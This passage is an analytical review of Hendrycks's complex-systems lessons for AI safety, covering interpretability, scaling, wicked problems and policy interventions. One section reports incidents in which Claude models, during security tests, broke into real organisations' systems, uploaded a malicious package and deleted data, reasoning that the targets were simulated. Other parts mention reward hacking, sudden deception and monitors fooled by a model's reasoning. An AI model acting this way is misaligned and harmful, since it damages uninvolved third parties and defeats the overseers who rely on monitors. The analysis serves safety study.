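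The first result contradicts the claim that every neuron in a layer is involved. The second is evidence against redundancy, which Hendrycks also includes in distributed functionality, because the remaining neurons could not take over. But 200 neurons are far more than one, and verb agreement is a simple grammatical rule. The researchers also left the model's attention components running, so the neurons are only part of the explanation.

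Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who contributed to the chapter on complex systems, make a fuller case against **mechanistic interpretability**, the attempt to reverse-engineer how AI systems work, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a useful explanation has to be simple enough for a person to understand, but a model's weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, someone could have built a far simpler model. They also argue that an explanation that leaves out detail will miss unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

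This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but researchers can explain one behaviour at a time, as Arora and colleagues did. The objection about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, because the patterns of activity it looks for across many neurons leave out detail too.

Their evidence from past research is stronger. In one study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a particular kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried different sentences. DeepMind spent months tracing how its Chinchilla model did a single task, and the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity into recognisable concepts, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

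Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and confirm many of these weaknesses. Many behaviours remain unexplained, and the most detailed methods need too much computing power for the largest models. They still expect such work to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can catch failures that ordinary tests miss. In one case, researchers used a model's internal activity to detect deliberately hidden bad behaviour, but their method looked for a broad signal and did not trace the mechanism step by step.

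Even very small networks have been hard to explain completely. Barez and colleagues describe networks that learned to combine mathematical operations such as rotations. One team published an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third found in 2025 that both accounts had left something out. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state how much of a model they examined. If researchers search the most influential tenth of a network's components and find no sign of a mechanism for deception, the mechanism could still be in the other nine-tenths.

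## The safety lessons drawn from complex systems

Hendrycks argues that nobody fully understands AI systems, or the societies that use them, in the way a watchmaker can understand a whole watch. He therefore draws on other complex systems for five lessons about making AI safe.

| Lesson | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Theory alone is not enough, so making AI safe will take some trial and error | Gall | Follows largely from the definition of complexity |
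| Subgoals can replace the original goal | Gall | Examples from companies and politics |
| A safe system may not stay safe when it grows | Gall | Some experiments with AI |
| Working complex systems usually grow from simpler ones | Gall | Examples of successes |
| A system that depends on human reliability is unreliable | Gilb | Everyday experience of human error |

John Gall was an American paediatrician who wrote *Systemantics* (1975), a half-joking collection of rules about why organisations and machines fail, later reissued as *The Systems Bible*. Tom Gilb is a software engineer known for his "laws of unreliability". Neither man measured how often his maxims hold.

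The lesson about trial and error needs little evidence, because if people cannot in practice work out a system's behaviour from its parts, they have to observe the whole system. Hendrycks compares this to medicine, where researchers run clinical trials because they cannot foresee all of a drug's effects on the body.

The lesson about scaling has some experimental support. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AI systems to control cars in a simulated motorway merge and rewarded them for high average speed. Small networks let traffic merge, but networks above a certain size learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that those already on the motorway could go faster. This raised their score but made the average journey worse.

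The other lessons are weaker. One is that subgoals can take over from the original goal. Hendrycks imagines a politician who wants to improve people's lives, concentrates on creating jobs, and ends up approving a factory that leaks toxic waste. This certainly happens, but the lesson doesn't help anyone predict when it will.

Gall's rule about growth has a different problem, because it considers only complex systems that work. Suppose engineers build 100 systems gradually and 10 from scratch, and a fifth of each group work. Of the 22 working systems, 20 (91%) grew gradually, even though the method made no difference. To support the rule, one would need to compare the success rates of the two methods, counting the simple systems that grew into complex failures.

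### When an experiment causes damage

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. A clinical trial starts with a few volunteers, and doctors can stop it if the volunteers fall ill. If an AI system escaped human control, people might not get a chance to try again.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three nines, and each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer. They argue that a risk to humanity's whole future is worth reducing without limit, because people cannot tolerate such a failure even once. But testing can establish only a limited number of nines. A developer needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident of three nines, and about 3 million for six. If a single failure would be irreversible, the developer has to test something less dangerous and hope the results carry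 over.

Even ordinary tests can do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and examined the cases in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

Each test asked a model to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work:

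- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties but stopped when it realised that they were real.
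- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The incidents support the lesson that theory is not enough. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It discovered this gap by accident, to the detriment of organisations that had not volunteered for a trial.

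Seeing the error also did not explain it. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

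They are poor evidence for the lesson about subgoals, though, because the danger came from pursuing the assigned goal too hard. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, which it needed to upload the package. Every step still served the original exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals.

The company has since recreated parts of the incidents in simulations. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. This makes it harder to learn by experiment, because a model may recognise a safe test as unreal, and a test realistic enough to convince it may put real people at risk.

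### Growing in small steps

The lesson that a safe system can become dangerous as it grows is consistent with the advice to start with a safe system and grow it. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, the page for this material on the book's website, says that scaling up a safe system does not guarantee safety but is more likely to succeed than building a large system from scratch. The advice still needs a reason why growing slowly is safer.

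In a hypothetical example, a lab makes a model 1,024 times larger by doubling its size ten times, and each doubling has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous new trait.

| Route to the full size | Share of dangerous traits that tests catch | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings, with tests after each | 90% | 5% |
| One jump, with tests at the end | 60% | 18% |
| One jump, with tests at the end | 90% | 5% |
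| Ten doublings, with tests after each | 90%, then none in the last three doublings | 17% |

Developing a system in small steps reduces risk only if it makes problems easier to catch or less harmful. It plausibly does both, because engineers would usually face one new trait at a time, in a weaker system.

The last row shows a danger that Hendrycks himself raises. A system might not try to deceive anyone until it could succeed, so deception could appear suddenly. Early tests would then look reassuring, and gradual growth would lose nearly all its advantage.

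Anthropic's tests also suggest that a model's behavior depends on more than its size. Mythos 5 behaved worse than the later Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic found that biased reasoning has generally become less common across its released models. More alignment training reduced it further. A developer who compares only model sizes could miss the effect of training.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give a more practical argument for starting early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Engineers designed many early internet protocols without much thought for security, and users still face security problems as a result. The argument supports building safety into small systems, though it does not show that they will stay safe as they grow.

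### People as safeguards

Gilb's law is obviously true if "unreliable" means that people sometimes make mistakes. Hendrycks quotes the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who said that blaming an accident on human failing is like blaming a fall on gravity. The remedy is to design the system so that one mistake cannot cause a catastrophe.

If a reviewer catches 95% of dangerous actions, 50 out of 1,000 get through. A second, equally good reviewer who works independently would reduce this to two or three. If the second reviewer just trusts the first, the number stays at 50.

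Hendrycks expects AI systems to act too fast for people to approve their decisions. He suggests having other AI systems oversee them, but warns that this brings its own risks. Anthropic later observed one of these risks when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, so the lesson applies only to a particular kind of AI oversight.

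*How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), also on Hendrycks's reading list, complicates Gilb's law. In it, the physician Richard Cook describes the people who run hospitals and power plants as the adaptable part of the system, who prevent accidents every day by adjusting to the unexpected. Stanislav Petrov did this when he judged the Soviet missile warning false. A designer who removes people to prevent their mistakes also loses their ability to catch other errors.

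### Wicked problems

Hendrycks distinguishes three kinds of challenge. A puzzle has one correct answer and comes with all the information needed to find it. A problem may require some investigation and have several solutions, but success is easy to recognise. A **wicked problem** has no agreed definition, no single correct solution and no clear point at which it is solved.

*Complex Systems for AI Safety* gives an example of each. Drawing up a school timetable is a puzzle, repairing a refrigerator is a problem, and plastic pollution is a wicked problem. When one university banned single-use water bottles from its campus, sales of sugary bottled drinks rose, because people often forgot to bring their own bottles. (A puzzle need not be easy. Some timetables are hard even for a computer.)

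*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) made the term well known. Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, thought the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail, because scientists had learned to deal with "tame" problems, while people with different values could not even agree on what a policy problem was.

Hendrycks adopts most of Rittel and Webber's account of wicked problems but makes an important change to its claim about trial and error. Rittel and Webber held that wicked problems leave no opportunity to learn this way, because every attempt has lasting consequences. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. Hendrycks says instead that attempts are risky but often the only way to find out whether a solution helps.

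Each view fits a different part of AI safety. Trial and error is good advice in a laboratory, as long as the effects can't spread outside it. Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 from the same moment many times, which no planner can do with a city. Once hundreds of millions of people rely on an AI system at work and at home, experimenting with it is much more like the motorway example.

This is one reason to doubt Hendrycks's claim that AI safety as a whole is a wicked problem. Keeping a test machine off the internet is an ordinary problem with a clear measure of success. Deciding how much risk a society should accept for the benefits of AI is closer to wicked, since people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Calling both problems wicked may discourage engineers from finishing the parts they can. The policy scholars John Alford and Brian Head argued in 2017 that problems can be more or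 less wicked in several respects, which fits AI safety's mix of problems better than a single label.

The label can also become an excuse for failure. If nobody can ever say that AI is safe, a company can describe a dangerous product as progress on an endless task. And if every wicked problem is unique, as Hendrycks writes, it is unclear how much anyone can learn about AI from ant colonies or road traffic. He allows that similar systems can offer some lessons, but does not explain how to tell which lessons will apply to AI.

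### Stable states and restoring forces

Hendrycks compares a complex system to a ball in a valley to explain why wicked problems resist solutions. The valley is a **stable state**, and a **restoring force** is whatever brings the ball back when someone kicks it uphill. He recommends changing the landscape so that the ball settles somewhere better. He calls his own uses of this analogy to interpret particular cases "largely speculative".

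His main example is Hoy No Circula, a 1989 Mexico City rule that bans most cars from the road one weekday a week, depending on the last digit of the number plate. In Hendrycks's account, emissions fell at first but soon rose above their earlier level, because people's wish to keep driving, the restoring force in this case, led them to buy second cars that were often old and dirty.

Hendrycks cites Davis (2008). *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* found no evidence that the rule had improved air quality by any measure, and found signs that it had put more vehicles on the road. A 2013 study by Gallego and colleagues fits Hendrycks's account better, since it found that the air improved at first but got worse within a year.

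The claim that people bought second cars is the doubtful part of this example. Guerra and Reyes (2021), in *Who drives, where, and when?*, reviewed 235 papers that mention such driving bans and found only nine that tested whether people bought second cars to avoid them. They also applied Davis's analysis of vehicle registrations to other parts of Mexico.

| Area | Estimated jump in registrations when the ban began |
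|---|---|
| Mexico City, Davis's estimate | 21% |
| Mexico City, new estimate | 22% |
| Aguascalientes, a state without the ban | 20% |
| The whole country | 18% |

Something other than the ban, such as the end of a long recession, probably caused most of the jump. A later study found that only 1.2% of households in Mexico City had two or more cars likely to be subject to the ban. Guerra and Reyes found that wealthier people who drive a lot often buy a newer, cleaner car that is exempt. Exempt cars now make up two-thirds of the traffic on weekdays and Saturdays. People do adapt to the rule, but not mainly by buying a second car, the response that made the rule a famous failure.

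Such bans do sometimes work. Of 40 studies of their effects on pollution or congestion around the world, Guerra and Reyes counted 20 that found an improvement, nine that found no effect or a worsening, and 11 with mixed results. Many of the successes were in Beijing, where buying a second car is difficult because buyers must first win a lottery.

The metaphor is also flawed because a restoring force can return a system to where it started, but it does not explain why the system would end up somewhere worse and stay there. Under Le Chatelier's principle, the chemical law that Hendrycks offers as a parallel, a system offsets only part of a change. His figures for antibiotics fit that description. Antibiotics were saving around 200,000 American lives a year in the early 2000s, and by 2019 resistant bacteria were killing over 35,000 Americans a year. The two figures measure different things,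 but they suggest that resistance has undone only a small part of the benefit.

### Finding a stable state in advance

The idea would be more useful if a government could identify a stable state before acting, for example by looking at how a system recovers from a temporary disturbance, such as a fuel shortage that stops people driving.

Suppose a city's traffic is normally 100 units and a fuel shortage cuts it to 80. When fuel returns, traffic rises to 84 in the first month and 87.2 in the second, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each month. A permanent policy that removes 4 units a month would then bring traffic down to 80, where the monthly recovery is also 4 units. The planner can check this forecast. If traffic instead returned to 100, people would have found a way around the policy that they had not needed during the shortage.

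This method requires a defined quantity, a measured rate of recovery and a disturbance similar to the policy. Without such measurements, "stable state" only describes whatever the system did after the policy failed. Even with them, the method would not reveal a second stable state that the system might move into after a larger disturbance.

Hendrycks's example of a changed landscape has the same weakness. Dutch politicians responded to a protest movement in the 1970s by building an extensive cycle network, and a 2018 report found that bicycles made up about 27% of trips in the Netherlands, more than in any other country it studied. That figure does not show how many people would cycle without the network. Cycling was common there long before the 1970s, and the country is flat, as Hendrycks mentions.

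Dutch cities also used rules. In 1977 Groningen divided its centre into four sectors and stopped cars from driving directly between them, which made many journeys faster by bicycle than by car. An article on Mexico City in Resources, an environmental policy magazine, also recommends stricter emissions standards and vehicle inspections over driving bans. How easily people can get around a policy matters more than whether it is a rule or a piece of infrastructure.

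### Telling successes from failures

Hendrycks describes several interventions that failed and three that succeeded, at least in part.

| Intervention | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cane toads to eat beetles in Australia | Toads spread and poisoned native animals | They had no natural predators there |
| Subsidy for renewable heating in Northern Ireland | Businesses heated empty buildings | The subsidy exceeded the price of the fuel |
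| Double-value goals in extra time at the 1994 Caribbean Cup | Barbados scored against itself | A draw gave it a second chance to win by two goals |
| Smallpox vaccination | Eradication by 1980 | An effective vaccine and no animal host |
| Montreal Protocol | The ozone layer began to recover | Substitutes existed and the treaty restricted trade |
| Campaigns against smoking | Fewer smokers in several countries | Warnings, smoking bans and help with quitting |

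Two of these failures do little to support the claim that theory is not enough. Subtracting the price of wood pellets from the subsidy would have shown that burning them was profitable, and working through the possible scores would have revealed the football loophole. Both organisers needed more analysis before they acted, and a trial run would have found the same mistakes more slowly.

The successes don't all fit Hendrycks's theory either. Smallpox had a known cause, one main remedy and a clear end, so it was a very difficult problem but hardly a wicked one. (He writes that it is the only infectious disease anyone has eradicated. It is the only human one, as vets eradicated the cattle disease rinderpest in 2011.)

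The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is a harder case for him. It was a ban, like Mexico City's rule, but it worked. If it had failed, one could easily have called the demand for refrigerators and spray cans a restoring force. Collective action theory explains the difference better. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that refused to join. That penalty made cooperation more attractive, as the Leviathan's did in the game between two states.

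To predict which group a new AI policy would join, a policymaker could ask how many actors must comply, what compliance would cost them, and whether they could evade the policy unnoticed. A description in terms of valleys and forces does not provide any of this information.

### Root causes and systemic factors

Hendrycks recommends looking past the event that set off a disaster to the conditions that made it likely. One could blame the Bhopal disaster on the workers who let water into the pipes, or on the managers who had neglected safety equipment and training. On the second view, some accident was bound to happen. Similarly, he thinks another crisis might have started the First World War if nobody had shot Franz Ferdinand.

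Hendrycks and Mazeika took this approach from safety engineering and cite Cook in support. They list factors such as safety culture, pressure to work fast, competition and the resources of safety teams. They also write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. On this view, research can be useful without fixing any particular failure.

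The advice is sensible but can go too far. People who are told that complex systems have no root causes might overlook a simple repair. Anthropic, for example, believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation would have removed the exposure, so it was worth fixing first, whatever else was wrong.

The same incidents also show why the repair is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it access on purpose, so there was no configuration error to fix. Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. It has since changed its monitoring, training and requirements for outside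 testing partners.

Claims about systemic factors are harder to check than claims about triggers. Nobody can rerun 1914 without the assassination, and the argument that something else would have started the war fits any outcome. Systemic claims are more convincing when there are many cases to compare, such as well-maintained and poorly maintained chemical plants.

### What became of the 2022 advice

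All five lessons appeared in a longer list in Woodside and Hendrycks's 2022 post on complex systems. The book merges the post's two maxims about goals, that systems develop goals of their own and that the goals of a system's parts come first. It also merges the two about the limits of theory, that nobody can ordinarily predict a complex system's failures from its structure and that people discover the crucial variables by accident. It changes "invariably" to "usually" in the claim that working complex systems have evolved from simpler ones.

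Hendrycks and Mazeika repeated the warning about subgoals, citing Gall, and the argument against root causes. The book's main additions are its discussions of wicked problems, stable states and past interventions.

The advice about AI research changed more. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, the overview of the 2022 series, named three pillars: learning from the methods of machine learning, avoiding safety work that makes AI more capable, and improving incentives and safety culture. The post on complex systems explained how to influence researchers. It recommended funding, prizes and well-defined tasks, arguing that leading researchers respond more to interesting problems than to warnings or money. In the book, Hendrycks still suggests changing research culture, but his worked example is about advocates trying to influence policymakers. He tells them to build relationships and keep up momentum until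 the political climate improves. Hendrycks and Mazeika had similarly urged researchers to have safety methods ready for a crisis, when leaders might suddenly want them.

The 2022 post also recommended spreading the field's effort across many lines of research, as an investor diversifies. This advice is not among the book's five lessons, and the case for it depends on numbers that the post did not give. Suppose one line of research has a 30% chance of solving a problem with full funding. If two independent lines would each have a 20% chance with half the money, funding both gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. If each would have only a 14% chance, the combined chance is 26%, and funding a single line is better.

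Hendrycks and Mazeika made the most testable proposal, which was that researchers measure whether a safety method also makes a model more capable in general, and prefer methods that improve safety alone. Their example was anomaly detection, which means flagging unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without making the classifier much more accurate. Researchers can make this comparison on an existing model without first deciding whether the model is a complex system.
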